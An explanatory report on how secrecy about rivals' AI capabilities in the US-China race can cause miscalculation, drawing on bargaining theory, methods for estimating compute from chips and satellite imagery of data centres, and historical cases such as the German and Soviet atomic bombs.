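# Secrecy about rivals' AI capabilities and the risk of miscalculation in races

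## Racing for advanced AI without knowing where the rival stands

Companies in the United States and China are competing to build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI), and both governments treat the outcome as a matter of national power. Each competitor can measure its own progress but has to estimate its rivals' from the products they release, the chips they buy and what its spies learn, and the rivals have reasons to make that difficult. A government that gets the estimate wrong may reject a settlement it should have accepted, or sabotage a programme that was never a threat. A company may skip safety tests to beat a competitor that was actually a year behind. Political scientists have studied the same problem in wars and arms races for decades, and writers on AI now draw much of their theory from that work.

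### The competitors

*Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) describes the American frontier (the highest capability anyone has reached) as largely a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. China has dozens of developers with competitive models, some from unexpected industries. DeepSeek, whose breakthrough wiped about $1 trillion off American technology stocks in early 2025, grew out of a side project at a hedge fund. The food-delivery company Meituan entered the field only in June 2026, with a model it had trained entirely on Chinese chips. So outsiders do not know which company to watch for the next strong Chinese model. Commentators disagree over whether China trails by weeks or by months, and Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University calls the gap "narrow and fragile" (quoted in Chan and Castillo, 2026, *As the world debates the risks of AI*).

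American leaders openly describe AI development as a race. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes President Trump ("WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!") and cites a congressional commission that in 2024 recommended a new Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent people. Superintelligence would far exceed that level. China's aims are less clear. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a study from the Center for a New American Security, finds that AGI is moving up China's list of priorities but is not the guiding aim that it is in Silicon Valley. The two countries' leaders discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks.

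Calling the competition a "race" implies more than anyone knows. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) instead compares it to a pentathlon, in which a country can lead in one event while trailing in another.

A developer creates a model in a training run, a long computation that turns data into a working system. Compute is the amount of calculation, and therefore of chips and time, that training or running a model takes. The training run produces a very large set of learned numbers, called the model weights, and anyone who copies the weights has the model. An internal model is one that its developer has built and uses but has not released, so a company may be able to do more than its products on sale show.

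### Why being first might matter

The race rests on the belief that a short lead could become a very long one. AI systems already do a good deal of the engineering at the companies that build them. If they come to do most of the research as well, each generation of models will help build the next one faster, and a developer who enters this loop a few months early may end up far ahead. This process is usually called an "intelligence explosion". In the most ambitious version, the winner gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on every rival. Rendall and colleagues collect analysts' proposals for how AI could provide this advantage. AI might find an enemy's missile submarines and mobile launchers, so that a first strike could destroy them all, or it might make possible an impenetrable missile defence.

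*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) includes experts who disagree about how much of this to believe. The political scientist James Fearon believes little of it. He argues that a country that fears for its deterrent can deploy decoys, move its launchers at random, disconnect its command systems from networks and keep other ways of delivering a warhead, while the attacker can never rehearse the strike under real conditions. A nuclear power can therefore respond to coercion, on anything it cares about enough, by raising the risk of nuclear war. This looks like a strong argument against the idea that a rival could conquer or disarm the United States or China. It applies less to countries without nuclear weapons, and it does not rule out a large economic lead. However, the CNAS study notes that a state with AGI would still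 have to turn it into wealth or military power, which may sometimes prove unworkable. Others expect espionage to erode any lead before its holder can use it.

Leaders will act on what they believe, whether or not Fearon is right. Karl Mueller, a RAND analyst writing in the same collection, thinks the true distance to AGI matters less for deterrence than what decision-makers expect. Even if a disarming first strike is technically impossible, a war can still start if one side thinks the other is about to be able to launch one.

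### Four unknowns

Someone in Washington who worries that China is about to develop advanced AI first, or someone in Beijing who worries the same about the United States, is making at least four guesses.

Competitors have to guess, among other things, what a rival's AI can do now. The rival's released models set a minimum, and its internal models are more capable by an unknown amount. Even a model that anyone can try is hard to judge. Rendall and colleagues write that AI can't be counted as easily as planes and missiles, and that assessments of its capabilities are imprecise and often inaccurate.

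A rival's pace is a separate unknown from its current position. A competitor six months behind will still be six months behind in a year if it advances at the leader's pace. If it makes eighteen months of the leader's progress in that year, it will catch up. The two cases look the same today. Mueller expects outsiders to have trouble monitoring the pace precisely. According to CNAS, the emergence of AGI might also be neither discrete nor observable, so there may be no clear moment for outsiders to detect.

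A rival's goals may also be unclear. Mueller raises the possibility that Chinese leaders might be content to let the United States reach AGI first, then obtain the results through espionage and rely on China's economy to make better use of them. A large new data centre would be about as consistent with that plan as with a race to build superintelligence.

Finally, the feared capability may not be possible. Nobody has shown that any machine could find every submarine, and Rendall and colleagues, who take the danger seriously, still call superintelligence a theoretical possibility for now.

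People confuse these questions because evidence on one feels like evidence on the rest. A satellite photograph of a data centre under construction gives some evidence about future compute but almost none about whether a leak-proof missile defence can exist. Suppose an adviser is 70 per cent sure of each of four judgements: that the rival is close, that it is moving fast, that it wants to dominate, and that the feared capability is possible. If the judgements are independent, the chance that all four are true is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 24 per cent, so the danger is unlikely even though each judgement is likely. The judgements are probably not quite independent, since a government that moves fast presumably wants something, so the real figure would be somewhat higher.

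The unknowns also differ in who, if anyone, has the answer. A rival's present capability and intentions are mostly private information, which the rival knows and the other side cannot observe, although the rival's intentions may change. Nobody knows whether superintelligence is possible. Speed is only partly private, because a company knows how much compute it has ordered and what it plans to train, but not how good its next model will be.

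A government can use spies or inspectors to learn what a rival knows, but not to learn what nobody knows yet. Shared ignorance also creates less conflict between rivals than private information does. If both sides put the same odds on superintelligence, they can bargain over it as they would over any other gamble, though they may well read the same evidence differently. When one side has private information, it has something to hide or exaggerate, and the other side knows this.

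### Miscalculation

Miscalculation means a harmful decision based on a wrong estimate of a rival's capability or intentions. The term excludes errors that change no decision and gambles that go badly despite sound estimates.

Overestimating a rival can produce haste. The AI policy researcher Miles Brundage, also in the 2025 collection, reports that the safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each allowed the company to relax its safeguards if others did so. If one of them wrongly concluded that a competitor was about to release a much stronger model with weak safeguards, it might relax its own. The competitor, which had planned no such release, would then have a real reason to follow, and both could end up with weaker protection.

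Underestimating a rival can lead a government to refuse a bargain it should have accepted. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) gives the example of Russia and Japan. During 1903 Japan repeatedly offered compromises over Korea and Manchuria. The tsar and his advisers did not want a war in Asia, but they were almost certain they would win one and that Japan would therefore not dare to start it. So they conceded nothing of substance. Japan's leaders had far better intelligence on Russian forces, and they knew how much a decade of reform had improved their own army. Their chief of staff put Japan's chances of winning at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan attacked in February 1904 and won the war.

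The estimates matter most when a government is considering striking first. A preemptive attack is made because the rival seems about to attack with weapons it already has; the standard example is Israel's strike on Egypt in June 1967. A preventive attack aims to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, as when Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981. The decision to make a preventive attack depends on guesses about how fast the rival is moving and what it will be able to do years from now, and for AI those are the guesses with the least evidence behind them.

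Mueller considers preventive attack the path to conflict most relevant to the AI race. Such an attack could take the form of cyberattacks, sabotage or the assassination of researchers as well as missile strikes. A proposed deterrence regime called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) would rely on the threat of sabotage. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) judge the probability of preventive war over AGI to be low in absolute terms. They also find that a state is more likely to fight to keep its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one, so the leading state may be the more likely attacker.

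### Conflict without any error

Sarah Kreps, the lead contributor to the 2025 collection, blames most of the danger on uncertainty about rivals' capabilities, intentions and thresholds, which she thinks drives miscalculation more than capability itself does. She points to the crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba between 1945 and 1962, when Washington and Moscow understood each other poorly. The theory of war, however, gives a reason to doubt that better information alone would remove the danger.

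Fearon argues that because war is costly for both sides, there should always be some settlement that both would prefer to fighting. He finds two convincing explanations for why rational governments fail to reach one. First, they may have private information about their strength or resolve and a reason to misrepresent it, so neither can find out which settlement the other would accept. Second, they may face a commitment problem, in which both can see a settlement that is better than war, but one of them will have a reason to break it later and nobody can force it to comply.

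A commitment problem can cause a war even when neither side is mistaken about anything. In Fearon's model, with invented numbers, states A and B are dividing something worth 1 a year. Each values next year's share at nine tenths of the same share this year, so owning the whole thing forever is worth 10. A war would settle ownership for good and would cost B 0.5. Today each side would win with probability one half, so fighting now is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 = 4.5 to B.

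Both states know that A's chance of winning will rise to 90 per cent next year. War will then be worth only 0.1 × 10 − 0.5 = 0.5 to B, and A will have no reason to leave B with more than that. This year, A can give B at most the whole 1. Peace is therefore worth 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1.45 to B, much less than the 4.5 it expects from attacking now, so B attacks. In Fearon's words, the declining state "fears the peace it will have to accept". A would willingly promise to stay generous after it has grown strong, but B has no reason to believe it.

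If A's chance were going to rise only to 55 per cent, waiting would be worth 1 + 0.9 × 4.0 = 4.6 to B, slightly more than fighting, so there would be no war. The war depends on the size and speed of the shift. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) shows that large, rapid shifts in power are the common mechanism behind preventive wars, preemptive wars and wars over territory that would make its owner stronger.

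Powell also gives a historical case in which learning more about an opponent brought war closer. Through the 1930s Britain made concessions to Hitler while it was unsure how much he wanted. After he occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia, the British government was less unsure, and it decided it would rather fight him than meet his demands. "I don't see any way of accommodating him," the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote a few days before the war.

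An intelligence explosion, if one is possible, would shift power about as far and as fast as anyone has imagined. That is presumably why *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a LessWrong essay that applies Fearon's two mechanisms to superintelligence, treats commitment as the greater danger. In practice the two mechanisms are hard to separate. B's decision in the example depends on whether A is heading for 55 per cent or 90, and in the AI race B would have to guess that from how fast it thinks progress will be and what it thinks is possible at all. A government that believes 90 when the truth is 55 will attack a rival it could have lived with. Better information would prevent that attack, but if the truth is 90, it would only confirm the government's reason to strike.

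## What an AI programme can hide and what outsiders can measure

Outsiders can easily observe some parts of an AI programme. Chips come from a handful of factories, and a large data centre shows up in satellite photographs. A better training method is harder to observe because it may exist only in some code and in the heads of the people who wrote it.

### Chips

TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and ASML in the Netherlands is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) think this concentration would let inspectors follow every new AI chip from the factory to its data centre. Even without inspectors, the research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips it counted worldwide to the companies that own them.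 Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace much of the rest. That would leave about a million chips unaccounted for, which is a rough upper limit on the size of any hidden cluster.

China's stock of AI chips is harder to count, because the United States restricts exports of the best chips and smugglers bring some in anyway. Analysts usually measure stocks in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would supply the same computing power. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts China's legal purchases at a little over 460,000, with a range from 395,000 to 570,000. For smuggled chips, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates between 290,000 and 1.6 million through 2025. Customs records support the suspicion of large-scale smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion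 of exports to China.

The fivefold range for smuggled chips matters less once the legal and home-made chips are added. Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents would be about a third of China's total, so the other two thirds come to about 1.3 million. If that figure is right, the total lies between 1.6 and 2.9 million, which is within a factor of two despite the uncertainty about smuggling.

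### Data centres and power

Chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so outsiders can usually identify a data centre by its cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which look odd on such a small building. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same air-cooled units as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 H100s fit in a shipping container with ordinary air conditioning.

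One image-recognition program found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below that size. Four sites are too few to set a precise threshold, and intelligence agencies may well do better.

Power lines are a second clue. A data centre with hundreds of thousands of chips uses as much electricity as a small city, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) notes that even public satellite images show the transmission lines to sites of that size. Thermal cameras can add evidence that a site is running. *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* describes an image of a 700 MW computing site that is sharp enough to show where heat escapes.

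A state that wants to hide a data centre could generate the power on site. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to a few hundred megawatts. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) compares places to hide chips equivalent to 100,000 H100s and finds the sea bed feasible but awkward. Satellites could probably spot the marine construction, though finding the finished site would be much harder. Maintenance is easier in a mine. An ordinary-looking industrial building is easier to set up than a mine, because a few more lorries and workers go unnoticed there.

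Such a project still needs transformers, cooling units and other specialised parts. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests that the suppliers' records could expose it. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders can't rule out a deliberately hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think a site at the upper end would be hard to hide.

### Measuring Huawei's site at Horinger

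Huawei, China's biggest developer of AI chips, owns one of the country's largest AI data centres, at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), written for Epoch AI, estimates the centre's capacity from satellite images and public documents.

They began by counting cooling units. The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings, but the northern buildings have so few cooling towers that they probably hold no powerful AI chips. Four buildings in the other zones have dense cooling. A statistical model based on the type, size and number of the units estimated that they can remove enough heat for the computers inside to draw 286 MW in total.

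Next they checked which buildings were running. One image showed what looked like water vapour above a cooling tower. In another, the fans had coloured ghosts, a sign that they were turning. Three of the four buildings seemed to be running by August 2026. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, a building-by-building log of the site, puts their combined power at 170 MW.

Satellite images cannot show the chips, so Cottier and Bye worked from estimates of Huawei's chip sales over time. Assuming that four months pass between sale and installation, they inferred that the site runs about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. A 910C does about 0.76 times the work of an H100, and they put the total at 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from 36,000 to 141,000. The world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 14 times as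 much computing power.

The top of that interval is almost four times the bottom. Only part of this uncertainty comes from the cooling, since Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts 80 per cent of its power estimates within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Much of the rest presumably comes from not knowing which chips the buildings hold and how full the racks are.

The method can also fail. Epoch AI's analysts once mistook the air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site for cooling towers and estimated an impossible 1.5 gigawatts. Some Amazon buildings that hold tens of thousands of AI chips have no obvious cooling equipment outside. Nobody was trying to hide the Horinger site, and Huawei's own documents helped the analysts study it.

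Coverage is improving quickly. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) covered 10 to 20 per cent of the world's AI supercomputing capacity. By December 2026, Epoch AI's newer database covered about 46 per cent of AI compute, though the uncertainty interval is wide, at 30 to 79 per cent.

Physical observation can also check announcements. In August 2026, *Envision, DeepSeek’s Ulanqab pivot taps China’s energy strengths, natl plan* (Global Times, 2026) reported that the Envision Galaxy Campus, also in Inner Mongolia, was complete and in operation, with a planned capacity of 2 GW. Tan, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues visited in September and reported in *We Visited China’s Stargate in Inner Mongolia* (2026) that the builders had delivered a first phase of 120 MW and that most of the campus was still a construction site. They put the campus's planned computing capacity at up to 800 MW. The two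 plans may count different things, but a reader who took 2 GW for existing capacity would have overestimated it by a factor of about 17.

Horinger is also a reason to think China would find it harder than the United States to hide compute, at least if it used its own chips. The site needs 170 MW for 81,000 H100-equivalents, or about 2.1 kilowatts each, which is roughly twice what a site full of real H100s needs. At that rate, a secret cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents would draw 21 MW, well above the minimum that satellites can detect. Outsiders will lose this advantage if chip efficiency keeps improving by a factor of about 1.6 a year, the rate that *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* reports, because that is a tenfold gain in five years. China can already avoid the extra power draw by using smuggled Nvidia chips.

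Even a perfect measurement of a site doesn't show who uses it or for what. OpenAI rents most of its compute, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* estimates the company's compute from its power figures and Nvidia's sales. Outsiders can also estimate spending. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. But the same chips can train a new model one week and answer customers' questions the next, and the spending figure doesn't separate the two.

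### Staff and data

Employees know things that photographs can't show, and sometimes they or people they've told leak them. In July 2026 a leaked talk to investors by DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, revealed details of the company's chips and infrastructure, which Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* then checked against what Huawei's hardware can do. Outsiders can't rely on leaks, but they can track who works where. Two of the eight proposals for international AI agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed would monitor researchers' employment.

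A developer can hide most of what its staff do by publishing less. As AI does more of the work, a foreign intelligence service also learns less from counting researchers. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic now reports three figures, one of which is how much of its research and development AI carries out.

Training data are almost invisible from outside, although they may explain more of the recent progress than new algorithms do. In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho considers it plausible that better data account for most of the gains. Purchases of data leave some trace, such as the revenue of more than $1 billion at Surge AI, which sells training data. But developers also use their models to write training material, which requires no supplier.

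### Algorithms

"Effective compute" is a developer's physical compute multiplied by the efficiency gained from better algorithms and data. If a team finds a way to reach the same capability with half the compute, its effective compute doubles even though its hardware hasn't changed. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) therefore calls chips, compute and data centres potentially unreliable proxies for progress, and cites the surprise over DeepSeek's model in January 2025.

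Nobody knows how fast these gains arrive. Ho's best guess is that software improvements cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of 10 each year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 50. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives a central estimate of 6 and a range from 1 to 50. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed about 4 in 2025, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives 16 to 60, based on the model that used the least compute to reach each level of capability. This is perhaps the most relevant figure for a rival that is behind.

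The estimates vary so much partly because developers rarely disclose how much compute a model took. Ho also acknowledges a flaw in his earlier work, which assumed that all companies have equally good software at any one time. That work therefore can't help anyone judge whether a rival's software is better or worse.

A rough calculation converts this uncertainty into time. Suppose analysts know a rival's physical compute exactly, but its algorithms could be three times as efficient as they think. If effective compute grows by a factor *g* each year, they could be underestimating the rival's progress by ln 3 / ln *g* years. If training compute grows fourfold a year and algorithmic efficiency grows threefold, *g* is 12 and the error is 0.44 years, or about five months.

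More recent growth rates change the result. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reports that training compute is growing fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency two- to sixfold. Combining the same compute growth with Ho's estimate of tenfold software progress gives *g* = 50.

| Compute growth per year | Software gain per year | Effective compute growth | Threefold error | Tenfold error |
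|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4× | 3× | 12× | 5.3 months | 11.1 months |
| 5× | 2× | 10× | 5.7 months | 12.0 months |
| 5× | 6× | 30× | 3.9 months | 8.1 months |
| 5× | 10× | 50× | 3.4 months | 7.1 months |
| none | 10× | 10× | 5.7 months | 12.0 months |

I included the last row because fivefold growth may be out of date. Ho writes that capabilities rose over the year before his essay without much growth in training compute, and Epoch AI's *AI software progress* notes that OpenAI used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5. So a threefold error corresponds to between three and six months.

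Relying on the smaller figures for software progress would understate the risk of misjudging a rival's efficiency. If software improves threefold a year, a rival needs an extra year of progress to be three times as efficient as expected. If it improves tenfold a year, the rival needs less than six months, so errors of that size become more likely.

At *g* = 50, the error in the Horinger estimate corresponds to about two and a half months in one direction and less than two in the other. This is somewhat smaller than the effect of the threefold error in algorithms.

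There is some evidence that an outsider who counts a rival's chips also learns something about its algorithms. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the transformer, the design behind current language models, with the older LSTM. In one small experiment the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient, and with thirty times more compute it was 26 times as efficient. The study attributes 88 per cent of the gains it measured (on a logarithmic scale) to innovations like this, whose benefits grow with compute. If the pattern holds, a rival that is short of chips can't get the full benefit of good ideas. But the experiments stopped at a hundred-thousandth of the compute to which the study extrapolates, and they left out improvements in data and the later stages of training.

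Strong models also need less compute than many people had assumed. In December 2026, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, drew attention to a statement by Anthropic that most of its frontier models had used no more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and often considerably less. A reply pointed out that the statement covers only most of the Claude models released in 2026, so the largest may have used more.

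By Epoch AI's figures, Horinger can perform 1.6 × 10²⁰ operations a second. A training run that achieved 40 per cent of that rate would reach 10²⁶ operations in about 18 days. A site with 10,000 H100s, which is about the smallest that satellites can reliably detect, would need about five months. A real programme also needs compute for experiments and failed runs, and a rival without Anthropic's methods would get a weaker model from the same amount of compute. Still, a hidden site big enough to train a very capable model no longer looks far-fetched.

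### Internal models

Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) that on 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. Zvi Mowshowitz adds in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. A competitor could work out from these figures that the model solved or made progress on roughly one problem in eleven, but not how large the model was, when OpenAI had trained it, or whether it was equally good at anything besides mathematics.

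Developers seldom say how long they hold back a finished model, so there is little evidence on the usual delay. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it seven months later, in March 2023. A company's latest product is also not always its most capable. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in 2026, it reported that the earlier Claude Mythos Preview scored higher on its internal capability index. Mythos scored 5.8 points above a trend that had been rising by 13.6 points a year, which put it about five months ahead of the trend.

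These delays can distort an estimate of the lead even when the released models are easy to compare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a Chinese company releases a model as good as one that an American company released five months earlier. If the American company had kept its model for six months before release and the Chinese company had kept its model for only two, they finished the models nine months apart. If the holding times were reversed, the gap would be one month.

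Companies sometimes choose to reveal more. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published figures for how well its models predict text after the first stage of training, a measure known as pretraining loss or perplexity. He conceded that this gives competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Anthropic responded in December with its own curve. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that labs rarely share such data and warns that the measure leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. A competitor could therefore know a rival's pretraining loss precisely and still misjudge what its finished model can do.

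The leading American companies keep their models' weights secret, while many Chinese developers publish theirs. An American laboratory can run a published Chinese model on its own machines, examine its design, retrain it and test it for as long as it likes. A Chinese laboratory studying a closed American model can only send it questions and read the answers, unless it steals the weights.

Washington therefore gets a much better view of China's released models than Beijing gets of America's, but that view is still incomplete. Hugging Face's *AI hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed* found no indication of which chips were used to train at least 40 per cent of top models. Press reports often say that DeepSeek trains on Huawei chips, but its technical documents don't mention this. Outsiders also can't learn anything about the model a company is now training from the weights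 of one it has published. A company that publishes quickly probably has less in reserve than one that waits, but outsiders can't check whether it published its best model.

### Are missiles easier to count?

Rendall and colleagues overstate the contrast between AI and missiles when it comes to hardware. Analysts can estimate the capacity of a large data centre from commercial satellite images, and estimates of a country's total chips may be accurate to within a factor of two. Missiles were never that easy to count. American satellites could count Soviet silos, but a mobile launcher could move between photographs, and no photograph showed how many warheads a missile carried.

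The contrast between AI and missiles holds much better for quality. Engineers have to fly a new missile before they can trust it, and foreign radar can follow the flight, whereas a developer can train and test a new model in the same building. New software can also triple a data centre's effective compute without changing how it looks from outside, but no software update will triple a missile's payload.

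Counting a rival's AI models would be pointless, because anyone who has the weights can copy them. But each running copy needs chips, so the rival's stock of hardware limits how many it can use at once. A government can therefore learn a good deal by counting chips if it fears millions of AI agents doing research or attacking its networks, but much less if it fears a single laboratory breakthrough.

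## How estimates of rivals go wrong

Governments have been guessing at their rivals' secret science since at least 1939. For the older cases, historians can now compare what each side believed with what the other was doing.

### The German bomb

Chemists in Berlin split the uranium atom in 1938. Physicists who had fled Europe, including Leo Szilard and Enrico Fermi, feared that Germany would use the discovery to build a weapon. In August 1939, Szilard and Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt in a letter. Roosevelt approved an atomic programme in October 1941. It grew into the Manhattan Project, which at its peak cost 0.4 per cent of America's gross domestic product.

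Houghton (2013), in *The Principal Uncertainty*, a history of American atomic intelligence, finds that American scientists thought Germany was between six months and two years ahead in developing an atomic bomb. They had good reasons to think Germany could build one, because it had led world physics for decades, its industry was strong, and nobody doubted that Hitler would pay for such a weapon. But these reasons were hardly evidence that a bomb was being built.

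In June 1942 Germany decided against a full atomic bomb programme. According to *Are you really in a race?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, armaments minister Albert Speer and the physicists thought a bomb would take three or four years, too long to affect the war. The arms industry needed the raw materials and workers for other weapons. Werner Heisenberg, the project's leading physicist, also couldn't promise that a chain reaction would not ignite the atmosphere. Research continued on a small scale. Walker argues in *Heisenberg, Goudsmit and the German Atomic Bomb* that it was still a real weapons programme and that its scientists knew what they were doing. The Americans were therefore right that a German project existed but wrong about its size.

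General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, sent a mission code-named Alsos to follow the Allied armies and look for German nuclear scientists and their papers. In November 1944, it found documents in Strasbourg that fleeing scientists had left behind. Samuel Goudsmit, the mission's scientific head, concluded that Germany had no bomb and was unlikely to get one soon, according to the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *The Race for the Bomb*. This was nearly two and a half years after the German decision. The Manhattan Project continued anyway, and the United States dropped two bombs on Japan in August 1945.

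British intelligence may have judged the German work to be experimental as early as 1942 without telling Washington, according to Military History Now (2018), a popular history site.

The Germans also misjudged the Americans. Ten captured German scientists, including Heisenberg, were detained in an English country house when they heard about Hiroshima, and hidden microphones recorded their disbelief. Heisenberg first suggested that the bomb had nothing to do with uranium and that some American amateur had fooled his own government. He presumably found it hard to believe that anyone else had managed what his group had not.

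Preparing for the worst case can be sensible even when it is unlikely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an official in 1942 gave Germany a 20 per cent chance of getting the bomb before the war ended. A German monopoly would mean a loss of 100 for the United States, while building an American bomb would mean a loss of 5 and prevent the larger one. The official should build it, because the expected loss from not building is 0.2 × 100 = 20, which is more than 5. Building would be the better choice at any chance above 5 per cent. The official can therefore act as if Germany were racing while believing that it probably isn't.

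People who spend years preparing for a 20 per cent risk may start to treat it as a fact. Preston (2017), a student thesis on the Allied effort, describes how fragmentary intelligence and fear of the worst case led the Allies to assume that Germany was trying to build a bomb. Calculations about a race can also leave out harms caused by one's own project. *Are you really in a race?* estimates that the Manhattan Project may have led to nuclear weapons a decade early, though this is speculative because nobody knows how fast the work would have gone in peacetime. Soviet spies also stole the project's secrets. If these effects raise the downside of building the American bomb from 5 to 25, the official should hold back.

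### The first Soviet bomb

After the war, American intelligence made the opposite mistake with the Soviet Union, underestimating how soon it could build an atomic bomb. Houghton reports a consensus among intelligence officers, scientists, the military and political leaders that the earliest probable date for a Soviet bomb was 1953. Groves thought the Soviets would need 20 years. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, four years after Hiroshima.

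The forecasters had little information from inside the Soviet Union, and many of them reasoned from the American and German programmes instead. Intelligence analysts use the term mirror-imaging for assuming that a rival works or thinks as you do. Groves knew how much industry his own bombs had required, and that Germany had failed to build one despite its strong industry. Others argued that Hitler's dictatorship had stifled its scientists and that Stalin's would do the same. Both arguments relied on Germany's failure, which was poor evidence of how long a determined dictatorship would need, because Germany had decided not to make the effort. Soviet spies in the Manhattan Project also shortened the work a good deal.

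An underestimate can be harder to correct than an overestimate. During the war Groves had brought scientists and intelligence officers together under one command. The government broke up that organisation after 1945, and because few people expected a Soviet bomb soon, nobody hurried to rebuild it. The CIA set up its Office of Scientific Intelligence only in January 1949. With little new information, analysts kept producing reassuring estimates, which removed the reason to fund better intelligence. In contrast, fear of a German bomb had led the government to fund the Alsos mission, which eventually showed that the fear was exaggerated.

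An estimate can be reasonable and still turn out to be wrong. A forecaster who gives an event a 20 per cent chance may have judged the evidence well even if the event happens. It is fairer to judge forecasters by the evidence available at the time and how hard they looked for more. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* holds that American scientists were "surely right" to press for a bomb in 1942, given how little they knew about the German programme. That judgement seems fair for the scientists, but less so for the alliance as a whole if London already had a good idea of the state of the German programme.

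The forecast of 1953 looks worse, because many of the estimates behind it used no information from the Soviet Union. Soviet secrecy was part of the problem, but Houghton thinks earlier historians overstated its role, and blames the scattered American agencies and a low opinion of Soviet science.

### Biological weapons

The Soviet Union overestimated the American biological weapons programme, and the United States underestimated the Soviet one. President Nixon renounced the American programme in November 1969, and the United States destroyed its weapons, but Soviet officials didn't believe the programme had ended. According to *Are you really in a race?*, they thought the Americans were ahead in genetics and would cheat on the Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972. At least partly for that reason, the Soviet Union violated the convention and built the largest biological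 weapons programme in history.

Western governments suspected that the Soviet Union had a biological weapons programme, especially after an anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk in 1979. They did not grasp its scale until 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its institutes, defected to Britain. The programme employed tens of thousands of people, and the West had largely missed it for well over a decade. During that time, the Soviet Union was competing with an American programme that no longer existed.

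Mirror-imaging probably explains part of this too. A government that was ready to cheat readily assumed that others would. Western officials who had decided that such weapons were not worth having may have expected Moscow to agree. Nixon's announcement was public and true, but it failed to convince. A country can hardly prove that it has no hidden weapons, as Iraq's government found in 2003, whereas it can prove that it has one by testing it.

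### DeepSeek-R1

The first big shock of this kind in AI came in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, a model trained to reason through problems step by step. Chow (2026), in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, recalls that in 2022 some experts put American technology three years or more ahead of China's, but after R1 they talked about a lead of months.

Investors were the most visibly surprised. They had bid up shares in chip and AI companies because they believed that building a frontier model required enormous spending, and DeepSeek appeared to have built one for about $6 million.

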